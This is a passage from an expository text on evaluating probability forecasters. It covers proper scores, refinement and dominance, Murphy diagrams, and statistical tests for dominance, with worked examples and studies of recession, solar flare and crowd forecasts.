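The first term is the same for every forecaster. Calibrated forecaster A therefore dominates calibrated forecaster B exactly when A's integral is at least as large as B's at every θ. Economists call this condition second-order stochastic dominance. DeGroot and Fienberg list it among the conditions equivalent to refinement, so dominance and refinement are equivalent for calibrated forecasters. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) gives a matching theorem for calibrated forecasts of averages.

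A more refined forecaster, roughly, spreads their forecasts further towards 0 and 1. DeGroot observes that, among calibrated experts, the best are those whose forecasts are hardest to guess in advance, since there is little point in consulting someone whose answer is predictable. The least refined forecaster always gives the base rate, and the most refined always says 0 or 1 and is always right. Many pairs of forecasters between these extremes cannot be ranked by refinement.

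### Two calibrated forecasters whom proper scores rank differently

Forecaster D, who always says 80% or 20%, is one half of such a pair. Forecaster C knows the answer to 38% of questions, on which C says 0 or 1, and says 50% on the rest. Half of all events happen, and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Their expected losses are:

| Score | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Log | 0.430 | 0.500 |
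| Spherical | 0.182 | 0.175 |

C leads on the Brier and log scores, and D leads on the spherical score. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because these are long-run averages.

Neither forecaster is more refined than the other. Someone who sees only C's forecasts can guess the outcome correctly at most 69% of the time, by using C's certain answers and tossing a coin for the rest. Adding noise to C's forecasts cannot raise this to the 80% that D achieves. Adding noise to D's forecasts also cannot turn them into C's certain and correct ones.

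The expected elementary scores show which users prefer which forecaster:

| Threshold | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 25% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.155 | 0.100 |
| 75% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 0.050 |

C's loss comes entirely from the 62% of questions on which C's forecast is 50%. At threshold θ, this loss equals 0.31 times the smaller of θ and 1 − θ. D's loss is 0.1 at every threshold from 20% to 80%. The two losses are equal at thresholds of about 32%, where 0.31θ = 0.1, and about 68%. D is better only between those two thresholds.

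A user who acts whenever the probability is at least 10% benefits from C, because C identifies some events that definitely will not happen. D's lowest forecast is 20%, so this user would act every time, whatever D forecasts. A user with a threshold of 50% mainly needs to know which outcome is more likely, and D gets that right more often.

On the Brier score, C gains 0.0245 from the outer thresholds and loses 0.0195 in the middle, so C wins narrowly. C also wins on the log score, which gives the outer thresholds more weight, gaining 0.111 there and losing 0.040 in the middle. The spherical score gives the middle enough weight to put D ahead.

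The same disagreement appears in the forecasters' Lorenz curves. Economists use a Lorenz curve to show what share of total income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. For forecasts, the curve shows what share of the sum of a forecaster's probabilities comes from its lowest forecasts. DeGroot shows that one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when the first's Lorenz curve is never above the second's.

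| Questions with the lowest forecasts | C's share of probability | D's share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 19% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Lowest 50% | 31% | 20% |
| Lowest 81% | 62% | 69.6% |

C's curve starts lower, rises above D's in the middle and ends lower, so the curves cross twice. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prove that the Lorenz curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as many times as their curves of expected elementary scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues had shown this for yes/no events, and Delong and Wüthrich extend it to forecasts of averages. They say that Lorenz curves that never cross are very rare in practice, which suggests that dominance is rare even among calibrated forecasters. They also show that when the curves cross once, one forecaster may still be better under a narrower class of scores.

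### When more information guarantees a better score

C has a source that is sometimes conclusive and otherwise gives no information, while D has a different source that is always available but wrong a fifth of the time. If one forecaster had all of the other's information and more, the ranking could be clear.

An ideal forecaster reports the true probability of the event given everything they know. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that if one of two ideal forecasters has all the other's information and more, the better-informed one has an expected loss at least as low under every proper score. Under a strictly proper score, the two tie only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

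For example, suppose one forecaster has a barometer and forecasts a 70% chance of rain on certain days. A second forecaster also has radar, which shows that half of those days have a 90% chance of rain and half have a 50% chance. The expected Brier score on those days falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The improvement comes entirely from users with thresholds between 50% and 90%, who now act on some of those days and not on others. At a threshold of 60%, the expected elementary score falls from 0.18 to 0.13. All other users act the same way with or without the radar, so their losses do not change.

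Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, presents a companion result in which only one forecaster has to be ideal. An ideal forecaster dominates anyone who uses only the same information, however that person turns it into a forecast. (Tsyplakov writes scores as rewards, so the ideal forecaster has the highest expected score.)

Both results follow from the definition of a proper score. Let q be the true probability given the ideal forecaster's information. The rival's forecast p depends only on that information or some part of it, so once the information is fixed, p is one possible report about an event with probability q. No report has a lower expected loss than q. Averaging over everything the ideal forecaster might learn shows that its expected loss is no higher than the rival's.

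The ideal forecaster's advantage depends on using the information well. Ehm and colleagues discuss a "sign-reversed" forecaster who knows the centre of a quantity's bell curve but reports it with the wrong sign. This forecaster gives a 20% chance that the quantity will be positive when the true probability is 80%, and vice versa. Someone who knows only the base rate says 50% every time. Since 50% always lies between the reversed forecast and the truth, this less informed forecaster dominates the sign-reversed one.

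### Why real comparisons seldom meet these conditions

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives three conditions under which every proper score ranks two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all the other's information, both must use correct models, and neither model can contain errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the score, and Patton argues that it usually does in realistic settings. The result concerns long-run average scores, so luck can change the ranking in a finite sample even when all three conditions hold.

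Patton illustrates each failure with forecasts of a continuous quantity, using a family of scores that includes squared error. Scores in this family can put more weight on errors at high or low values. To illustrate the failure caused by different information, Patton compares two forecasters who both make ideal use of what they know. One sees a signal of ordinary variation, which moves the quantity up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other sees a signal of a crisis, which occurs 5% of the time and lowers the quantity by 5. The crisis forecaster does better under scores that emphasize low values, and the other does better under scores that put enough emphasis on high values. C and D show that the ranking can also depend on the score for yes/no events.

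To study estimation error, Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five. He compared a correct model that used five past values with a simpler model that used only two, estimating the parameters of both from the latest 36 observations. The correct model did better under squared error and similar scores. The simpler model did better when the score put strong emphasis on either high or low values, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

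Patton compared two simple, incorrect models on a similar series. One forecast the latest value, and the other forecast the average of the latest two. Repeating the latest value did better under scores close to squared error, but averaging did better under scores further from it.

Rankings also changed with the score in real data. In Patton's study of US inflation forecasts, the Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of consumers. The order changed under scores that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Patton concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should announce the exact score in advance, so that a forecaster with an imperfect model can fit it to that score.

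Two forecasters may know different things even if their records look identical. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who each say 75% three quarters of the time and 25% the rest of the time. Their joint forecasts are distributed as follows:

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | How often | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 9/16 | Always |
| 75% | 25% | 3/16 | Never |
| 25% | 75% | 3/16 | Never |
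| 25% | 25% | 1/16 | Always |

Every proper score gives the two experts the same expected loss. But the event happens exactly when they agree, so someone who hears both can predict it perfectly. When one expert dominates another, the dominant expert is the better choice if only one is available, but consulting both may be better still.

An outside evaluator also has trouble verifying that a forecaster is ideal. Tsyplakov notes that a central bank may use internal data that the public cannot see. An evaluator who does not know what information went into a forecast cannot check whether the forecaster used it fully. The evaluator can only check whether the forecast is calibrated given the forecast itself and what the evaluator knows, and can never be sure of having looked for every flaw. Tsyplakov advises building or finding the best rival forecast available and testing the two against each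 other.

### Calibration as a standard of comparison

Schervish distinguishes two reasons for comparing forecasters. One is to find out who gave better forecasts in the past, and the other is to judge who will give better ones in future. A method that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

When the forecasts and outcomes are already known, an evaluator can compute each forecaster's average elementary score at every threshold and see whether one was ever worse than the other. This comparison doesn't require calibrated forecasters or any assumptions about how the events came about.

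Schervish objects to using calibration for this purpose because calibration, when defined by frequencies, describes a forecaster's long-run behaviour. Over a short record, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually look miscalibrated. If D correctly gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, exactly eight of them will happen only 30% of the time.

Grading forecasters on their short-run calibration also rewards hedging. Suppose an evaluator groups questions by the stated probability, squares the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the results over the questions. A forecaster believes five independent events each have a 90% chance and five others each have a 10% chance. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.018. Saying 50% on all ten questions halves it to 0.009, because the frequency among ten events is more predictable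 than among five. This calibration penalty is therefore not a proper score. Under the Brier score, the same hedge raises the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.25.

A miscalibrated forecaster can also dominate a calibrated one. Suppose a forecaster says 80% or 20% equally often, as D does, but the outcome it favours happens 95% of the time. This forecaster is badly underconfident but still dominates D, which is perfectly calibrated. For thresholds between 20% and 80%, the underconfident forecaster's expected elementary score is 0.025 and D's is 0.1, and the two tie at all other thresholds.

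Judging which forecaster will be better in the future requires beliefs about how forecasts and outcomes will be related, including whether new questions will resemble the old ones. DeGroot and Fienberg allow for this by letting the frequencies in their theory be long-run limits, actual frequencies in a finite record, or the probabilities of an observer comparing the forecasters. They adopt the observer's probabilities, so two observers can disagree about whether one forecaster is more refined than another.

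Calibration then depends on the observer too. DeGroot calls an expert well calibrated for you if you would adopt their forecast unchanged as your own probability. Two experts might each meet this definition if you could hear only one of them. But after hearing the first, you would usually combine the second's forecast with the first's instead of adopting it unchanged, so the second would no longer be well calibrated for you.

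## Comparing two forecasters at every threshold: Murphy diagrams and tests

Once the outcomes of a set of questions are known, an evaluator can plot each forecaster's average elementary score against the decision threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram. One forecaster dominates another on those questions if its curve is never above the other's.

### Drawing the diagram

To draw a forecaster's curve from n questions:

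1. Pick a threshold θ.
2. Count the false alarms F (the forecast was above θ but the event did not happen) and the misses M (the forecast was at or below θ but the event happened).
3. Plot the average loss, s(θ) = [θF + (1 − θ)M]/n.
4. Repeat for other thresholds.

The counts change only at probabilities that the forecaster stated. Between those probabilities, the curve is a straight line with slope (F − M)/n. It can jump at each stated probability, so diagrams of real data look jagged.

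In the ten-question example, B's curve rises from 0 to 0.16 as the threshold approaches 32%, where it drops to 0. It jumps back to 0.16 at 68% and then declines to 0 at 100%. A's curve jumps to 0.104 at 1%, because A gave a 1% chance to an event that happened. From 5% it declines steadily, apart from a small jump at 95%.

There are infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1, but an evaluator does not have to check them all. Ehm and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the two curves at each probability that either forecaster stated, and just below it. Between neighbouring stated probabilities, the difference between the curves is a straight line, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends. Two forecasters who answer n questions state at most 2n different probabilities, so at most 4n comparisons settle whether one dominates the other in the sample. A and B stated only five:

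| Stated probability | A's loss minus B's, just below | A's loss minus B's, at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +0.099 |
| 5% | +0.095 | +0.070 |
| 32% | −0.092 | +0.068 |
| 68% | +0.032 | −0.128 |
| 95% | −0.020 | 0 |

The table has both positive and negative values, so neither forecaster dominates. The "just below" column matters because B's loss drops suddenly at 32%. An evaluator who looked only at 32% itself would miss A's advantage between 1/6 and 32%.

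### Reading crossings and areas

Users whose thresholds lie on opposite sides of a crossing should prefer different forecasters, and the vertical gap between the curves shows how much the choice matters. At a threshold of 10%, A's curve is 0.04 above B's. For the farmer who could pay 100 to prevent a frost loss of 1,000, that gap is worth 40 per decision.

The area under a curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. If a single forecast is p and the event does not happen, every user with a threshold θ below p has a false alarm and loses θ. The curve therefore forms a triangle with base and height p, and its area is p²/2, half the Brier score of p². If the event happens, the triangle has base and height 1 − p, and its area is (1 − p)²/2. The relationship still holds after averaging over questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary score, so in their diagrams the area is the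 full Brier score and the height at 50% is the error rate.

The area can be misleading for other scores. The strip between 1% and 5% takes up only 4% of the diagram's width, so someone comparing areas by eye would barely notice it, but B's log-score advantage there is larger than its overall lead on that score.

The plot is much older than the name "Murphy diagram". Ehm and colleagues trace it to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier on the economic value of weather forecasts, and to a 1977 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy distinguished three versions, which showed the average expense of relying on a forecast, the saving compared with always using the base rate, and the forecast's value as a fraction of a perfect forecast's. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, machine-learning researchers proposed the same plot in 2011 under the name "Brier curve".

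### Recessions and solar flares

Ehm and colleagues compared US recession forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those from a probit model over 186 quarters between 1968 and 2014. The probit model, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Both gave a probability that the current quarter was a recession, defined as any quarter in which real GDP fell.

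The survey had the lower average loss at every threshold, so it also had the better Brier, log and spherical scores. It tended to give higher probabilities than the model during recessions and lower ones at other times. Ehm and colleagues attribute this partly to economic news from within the quarter, which was available to the panellists but not to the model. However, the 95% confidence bands around the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds, so the survey's lead at higher thresholds could have been due to chance.

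Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. A flare of class C1.0 or stronger occurred on 30% of those days. The forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) dominated those of the Korean Space Weather Agency. But the Korean forecasts' Murphy curve crossed the curve for Trinity College Dublin's method, which explains why the Korean forecasts had the better Brier score and the Dublin method had the better log score. The Dublin method was better at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were better above 50%. At 50% the two were almost level, with error rates of 27.5% and 27.3%.

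For larger flares (class M1.0), which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days, one entrant, NICT, gave only probabilities of 0 and 1. It made the same mistakes at every threshold, so its curve is a straight line. NICT's log score was infinite, but it had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasts. The diagram shows that it also had the lowest loss at most thresholds, so users with those thresholds would have done best with NICT.

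### Adding calibration and discrimination

A Murphy diagram shows which users a forecaster serves badly, but not why. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore place it beside two other plots and call the set a triptych:

- **A reliability diagram** plots the observed frequency of the event against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.
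- **A ROC curve** plots the share of events that a user would catch against the share of non-events that would set off a false alarm, as the threshold varies. It shows discrimination and ignores calibration.

The other two plots show why the Korean and Dublin curves cross. The Korean forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, while the Dublin method discriminated better but gave probabilities that were too high. Exaggerated probabilities cause false alarms, which the score penalizes lightly at low thresholds and heavily at high ones, so it makes sense that the Dublin method did worse at high thresholds.

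| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The last column shows the Brier score minus miscalibration. Recalibration would move the Dublin method well ahead of the Korean forecasts and remove the crossing between their Murphy curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as many times as their ROC curves, and the Dublin ROC curve is above the Korean one throughout. An evaluator who can recalibrate forecasts before using them should therefore choose the Dublin method, whichever scoring rule they use. The gain would probably be smaller on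 new data, because the recalibration here is fitted and tested on the same days.

Neither extra plot is enough alone. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurers, compares two ways of setting premiums. One charges each customer their true future claim plus a small constant, and the other charges everyone the average. Only the second is calibrated, but the first is a far better predictor. The recession survey is a milder, real example. Over 61 quarters, the panel's average forecast for the next quarter was worse calibrated than one frequent participant's (0.045 against 0.019). But the panel's average discriminated much better (0.104 against 0.053) and had the better Brier score (0.118 against 0.143).

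Delong and Wüthrich also divide the loss at each threshold of the Murphy curve into the same three parts as an average score: miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. B's forecasts separate the ten events perfectly, so miscalibration accounts for all of B's loss at every threshold.

### Confidence bands at a single threshold

All these comparisons are about past questions. To judge whether a gap reflects a lasting difference, an evaluator has to allow for luck.

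The usual test is the one Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. At a fixed threshold, the evaluator takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses on each question, averages the differences, and divides the average by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the forecasters are equally good in the long run. When questions follow one another in time, as quarterly recession forecasts do, the standard error also has to allow for correlation between neighbouring periods.

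Repeating the calculation at every threshold produces a band around the difference curve. Ehm and colleagues draw these bands at 95%, as does the software for comparing forecasts of averages published in *Murphy diagrams in R* (Hyndman, 2015). The bands are pointwise, meaning the 95% applies to each threshold separately.

Pointwise bands can mislead anyone who scans the whole diagram for a gap. With ten independent tests of equally good forecasters, the chance that at least one 95% band excludes zero is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share many of the same questions, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still usually above 5%.

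Curves can also cross by chance. Ehm and colleagues compared inflation forecasts from surveys of professionals and consumers over 129 quarters. The curves crossed clearly, with the professionals better at low thresholds and the consumers better at high ones. But the confidence bands for the difference between the curves included zero at every threshold, so the data did not establish a lasting advantage for either group.

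### Testing all thresholds together

A joint test assesses the whole curve at once. Its hypothesis is that forecaster J dominates forecaster K, and the evaluator rejects it if K does better at some threshold by more than chance would explain.

*Murphy Diagrams* (Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues, 2017) runs a one-sided test at each point on a grid of thresholds. It then repeatedly swaps the two forecasters' labels at random in each period to see how small the smallest p-value tends to be when there is no real difference, and uses the results to correct the original p-values for the number of thresholds tested. It rejects dominance if the smallest corrected p-value is below the chosen level.

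Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, use a single measure of the whole curve:

1. For each question, compute J's loss minus K's at every threshold.
2. Add up these difference curves and measure the area where the total is above zero, which is where K did better.
3. For each question, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the sign of that question's whole curve.
4. Measure the area again, and repeat many times.

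The p-value is the share of repetitions with an area at least as large as the original. If the forecasters are equally good, swapping their forecasts should not matter. Each toss reverses a question's curve at all thresholds together, so the test accounts for the correlation between thresholds.

Ehm and Krüger applied the test to the recession data, using both the area and a version that squares the gaps first:

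| Hypothesis | p-value, area | p-value, squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The probit model dominates the survey | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| The survey dominates the probit model | 0.987 | 0.986 |

They could therefore reject the claim that the model dominates the survey. The high p-values in the second row show that the data are compatible with the survey dominating the model, but they do not prove that it does. To prove dominance, an evaluator would have to rule out even a small disadvantage at every threshold, and the pointwise bands show that 186 quarters are too few for that.

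Both tests have gaps in their theory. Ehm and Krüger's test of dominance relies on an inequality they state as a conjecture. Ziegel and colleagues note that swapping labels assumes more than equal average losses, and they do not know whether the discrepancy disappears in large samples. In simulations, both tests rejected true hypotheses at about the intended rate or less often.

The ten-question example has 1,024 combinations of coin tosses, few enough to check them all. The p-value is 0.50 for "A dominates B" and 0.49 for "B dominates A", so neither can be rejected. All the evidence against A comes from one question, the one where A gave the event 1%. Half of the combinations leave that question's sign unchanged, and each of those produces an area at least as large as the original. A single mistake, however bad, therefore cannot by itself produce a small p-value in this test.

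Evaluators often check results repeatedly as questions resolve, and stopping when one forecaster is ahead makes false positives more likely. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) addresses this with e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid however often evaluators check the results. The method compares forecasters under one chosen score, so it does not test dominance.

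### Why extreme thresholds go almost untested

A question helps to compare two forecasters at a given threshold only if their forecasts are on opposite sides of that threshold. Otherwise, users who follow either forecaster act the same way and have the same loss. The curves are therefore identical at thresholds lower than every forecast, or at least as high as every forecast, and dominance in a sample is no evidence about which forecaster is better for users with thresholds that extreme.

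Even within that range, there may be few questions that separate the forecasters. At a threshold of 3%, only one of the ten questions separates A from B, and B's advantage between 1% and 5%, which decides the log score comparison, comes entirely from that question. If m questions separate the forecasters at a single threshold and all favour the same one, a sign-randomization test at that threshold cannot give a p-value below 1/2^m, so at least five such questions are needed to get below 5%.

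The events that matter at low thresholds are also rare. Suppose J forecasts 0.5% and K forecasts 2% on each of 100 independent questions, and users act when the forecast exceeds 1%. If J is right, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens. If K is right, the chance is still 13%. When none happens, J's user loses nothing and K's user loses 0.01 on each question, so J looks better at that threshold whichever forecaster is right.

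The Diebold-Mariano test fails here because the difference is the same on every question, so its estimated standard error is zero. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) reports the same problem in a simulation with a related family of scores, where the variance was zero in part of the grid, so no test was possible there.

If J is right, it takes about 800 questions for the expected gap at the 1% threshold to reach two standard errors, and only about four of the 800 events would happen. At a threshold of 50%, about 100 questions are enough to separate a correct forecast of 40% from a forecast of 60%. An evaluator with a few hundred resolved questions may therefore have good evidence about the middle of the diagram and almost none about the ends, which carry much of the weight in the log score.

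### When neither forecaster dominates

A Murphy diagram often shows no overall winner. In Ehm and colleagues' diagram of ten simulated forecasters, only three of the 45 pairs show dominance. Ziegel and colleagues concede that the lack of a winner may be undesirable when someone has to make a decision. More data do not always help. Ziegel and colleagues compared two models of risk in the German DAX share index over 2,494 trading days and could not reject dominance in either direction (p = 0.17 and p = 0.92).

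The objection matters little to a user who knows their own threshold. Someone who acts at 50% should choose B over A, and the crossings elsewhere are irrelevant. Someone who knows only a range can check whether one forecaster dominates within it. Ehm and Krüger point out that their test also works on a limited range, and the result then applies to every scoring rule that puts all its weight in that range.

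The choice of range can decide which forecaster wins, though. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares two invented forecasters of waiting times, OptimisticOmar and PessimisticPenny. Omar does better on average over thresholds up to 6 months, but Penny does better when the range extends to 12 months. Evaluators should fix the range before seeing the curves, because otherwise they could choose one that favors a particular forecaster.

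The objection is stronger for contests and leaderboards, which have to rank every entrant. If two entrants' curves cross, the diagram doesn't determine which ranks higher until someone decides how much weight to give each threshold.

When the aim is to get good forecasts rather than to name a winner, it may be better to combine the two forecasters. De Carvalho and Rua (2016), in *Discussion of "Of quantiles and expectiles"*, suggest using summaries of Murphy diagrams to decide how to combine them. Even a simple average of A's and B's forecasts beats both forecasters on the Brier score (0.074), log score (0.291) and spherical score (0.076), although it dominates neither of them.

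## Rankings of human forecasters under different scores

The first researchers to rescore real forecasts concluded that the choice of proper score hardly mattered. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that forecasters' average scores put them in "essentially the same" order whichever rule he used, and Winkler reported similar rankings in 1971 from forecasts of American football. Both compared only the Brier, log and spherical scores. Later studies found larger disagreements, partly because they followed individual forecasters and partly because they tried a wider range of scores.

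### High correlations and large individual moves

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reanalyzed Staël von Holstein's data. In one experiment, 30 people gave weather forecasts with three to eight possible outcomes. The correlation was 0.88 between the Brier and log rankings, 0.83 between spherical and log, and 0.98 between Brier and spherical. Yet one person ranked 11 places higher under the Brier score than under the log score, and 15 places higher under the spherical score. Another ranked 9 places lower under both the Brier and spherical scores than under the log score.

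Bickel added five years of exam results from Stanford University, where 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers on 15 questions. The correlations between students' total scores under different scoring rules were all above 0.99. The correlations were lower on single questions, and on one question at least a tenth of the students would have lost 21% or more in rank if the Brier score had replaced the log score.

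Much of this movement is possible only with three or more outcomes, because the Brier and spherical scores then also depend on how a student spread the remaining probability, while the log score does not. Suppose one student gives 60% to the right answer and 40% to one wrong answer, and another gives 55% to the right answer and 15% to each of three wrong ones. On Brier's original scale, the first student's loss is 0.32 and the second's is 0.27, so the second student scores better despite giving the right answer less probability. Bickel (2010) reports in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* that the Brier score would have ranked about 6% of the Stanford students behind someone less confident of the right answer on a typical question, and more than 28% on the worst question.

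All three scores rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes/no question, because each depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Bickel's simulations, which simulate one question at a time, therefore show a correlation of exactly 1 for two outcomes. Over several questions, the scores can rank forecasters differently, as the example of forecasters A and B showed.

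### Ten forecasters on 21 questions

In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) tested yes/no questions, where earlier work had found the three common scores most alike. Their data came from a website, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, where members of the public forecast world events. Volunteers chose their own questions, so few had answered the same ones. Merkle and Steyvers found ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21 questions and ranked those forecasters under three scores. The third, beta (9, 3), is from the beta family and puts most of its weight on high thresholds, with a weighted average of 75%.

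They could not publish the real forecasts, but they released artificial ones that mimic them and give the same rankings under all three scores. The last column of the table shows the log ranking calculated from the artificial forecasts when every probability is kept between 1% and 99%.

| Forecaster | Brier | Log | Beta (9, 3) | Log, limited to 1–99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
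| 9 | 2nd | 5th | 4th | 3rd |
| 1 | 3rd | 10th | 3rd | 5th |
| 5 | 4th | 1st | 5th | 2nd |
| 6 | 5th | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| 7 | 6th | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| 8 | 7th | 8th | 7th | 7th |
| 2 | 8th | 4th | 8th | 6th |
| 4 | 9th | 7th | 9th | 10th |
| 10 | 10th | 6th | 10th | 9th |

The correlation between the Brier and log rankings is only 0.15. It is 0.81 between Brier and beta (9, 3), and 0.31 between log and beta (9, 3).

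In the artificial data, forecaster 1 ranks third under the Brier score but last under the log score because of confident misses. Only three of the 21 events happen, and forecaster 1 gives two of them a probability of zero. Those two questions account for 82% of forecaster 1's total log loss. Forecaster 5 has almost the same Brier score (0.167, against 0.164 for forecaster 1) but makes no mistake that large, and has less than half the log loss (0.49 against 1.07).

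The size of the fall depends on how the researchers treat forecasts of 0 and 1. Five of the ten artificial forecasters, including the Brier winner, give a probability of 0 to something that happens or 1 to something that doesn't, so their log scores would be infinite. Merkle and Steyvers avoided this by coding 0 as 0.0001 and 1 as 0.9999, which makes the penalty for such a mistake 9.2. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, the penalty is 4.6, forecaster 1 comes fifth, and the correlation with the Brier ranking rises from 0.15 to 0.83.

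The tighter limits remove only the users who would act on a chance below 1% or act only on one above 99%. So almost all the disagreement between the Brier and log rankings of these ten people concerns users with extreme decision thresholds. For other users, the older finding of broad agreement roughly holds.

Other evaluators treat zeros more harshly. In Bickel's course, a student who gave the right answer a probability of zero on the midterm had to drop the class or fail it. Students could avoid this by choosing in advance a small probability to replace any zeros.

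### How a high correlation can hide a new winner

Forecaster 7 ranks first under the beta (9, 3) score but only sixth under the Brier score, even though the two rankings have a correlation of 0.81 and the same bottom four. With ten forecasters, moving the first to sixth place and leaving the others in order lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.82.

The effect is stronger in larger groups. Among 100 forecasters, the correlation is still 0.999 if the winner drops to eleventh and everyone else keeps their order. The correlation shows whether two scores broadly agree, but an evaluator who is awarding a prize or hiring the best forecaster has to look at the top places directly.

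Forecaster 7's win also shows that beta (9, 3) rewards avoiding false alarms. None of this forecaster's artificial probabilities is above 64%, so users with higher thresholds never act. They miss all three events but have no false alarms, and at a threshold of 75% a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. Someone who answered 0% to all 21 questions would have beaten all ten forecasters under this score. They would have come second under the Brier score, because so few of the events happened, and last under the log score, even with zeros coded as 0.0001.

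### Dominance and luck among the ten

These artificial forecasters are the ten in Ehm and colleagues' Murphy diagram. One forecaster dominates the other in only three of the 45 pairs. Forecaster 3 dominates forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominates forecaster 10, so each of these pairs is in the same order in every column of the table.

Forecaster 3 has the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but forecasters 2, 5, 7 and 9 each beat all the others at some thresholds. Forecaster 9, for example, is the best choice for users whose threshold for acting is between 2% and 4%. Often a single question keeps one forecaster from dominating another. Forecaster 3 gave a probability of 100% to one event that did not happen, and without that question it would dominate forecaster 7 as well.

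With 21 questions, luck could explain much of the order. If the questions are independent, forecaster 3's lead over forecaster 9 on the Brier score is about 0.7 standard errors. The lead over forecaster 8 is only 1.4 standard errors, even though forecaster 3 dominates forecaster 8 in the sample. The ranking under any score that emphasizes misses depends mainly on the three events that happened.

The ten people may also have been more active than most volunteers, because Merkle and Steyvers picked people who had answered the same questions. They note that correlations might vary less with more forecasters, although each forecaster could then move up or down more places in the ranking. Their result shows that common scores can disagree sharply about real people answering yes/no questions, but we can't tell from ten people how often this happens.

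Different scores can also agree. Machete describes a 2011 study by Boero and colleagues that compared UK inflation forecasts from the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee with those from a survey of outside forecasters. Three scores, including the log score, ranked the two sources similarly.

### Whether the average forecast beats individuals

Merkle and Steyvers' second comparison concerns the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's forecasts usually beats most of those people. They took 624 forecasters who had answered at least eight questions and compared each one with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen.

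| Score | Individuals whom the average beat | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 519 of 624 | 83% | 80–86% |
| Beta (0.4, 3.45) | 333 of 624 | 53% | 49–57% |

Under the second score, the average does only slightly better than a typical individual. This score has an average threshold of about 10%, and it penalizes the worst possible miss 8.6 times as heavily as the worst possible false alarm.

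The wording of the questions explains this. A "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or a new conflict, and most such changes did not happen. According to Merkle and Steyvers, the average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay the same, but it gave too low a probability to some of the changes that did happen. Individuals predicted change more often, so they incurred the heavy penalty for missing it less often.

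Their extra false alarms added little to their loss. Under beta (0.4, 3.45), a 70% forecast for an event that does not happen already receives about 97% of the loss of a 100% forecast. Someone who expects a change can therefore exaggerate with almost no additional loss.

The Brier and log scores favor averaged forecasts more than beta (0.4, 3.45) does because their losses rise ever more steeply as a forecast moves away from the outcome. The loss of an averaged forecast on a question therefore can't exceed the average loss of the individual forecasts. Under beta (0.4, 3.45), this guarantee fails because, when the event doesn't happen, the loss rises less and less steeply once the forecast is above 14%.

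Merkle and Steyvers found this score by searching the beta family for one that made the crowd's advantage disappear, and they do not recommend it for practical use. The result shows how much a conclusion can change with the choice of strictly proper score, but not that a typical alternative to the Brier score would change it that much. The average beat just over 80% of individuals whenever α and β were equal, as they are for the log score. Switching from Brier to log, which reshuffled the ten forecasters, therefore made almost no difference to the comparison between individuals and the crowd.

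### Fixing the cost of a false alarm first

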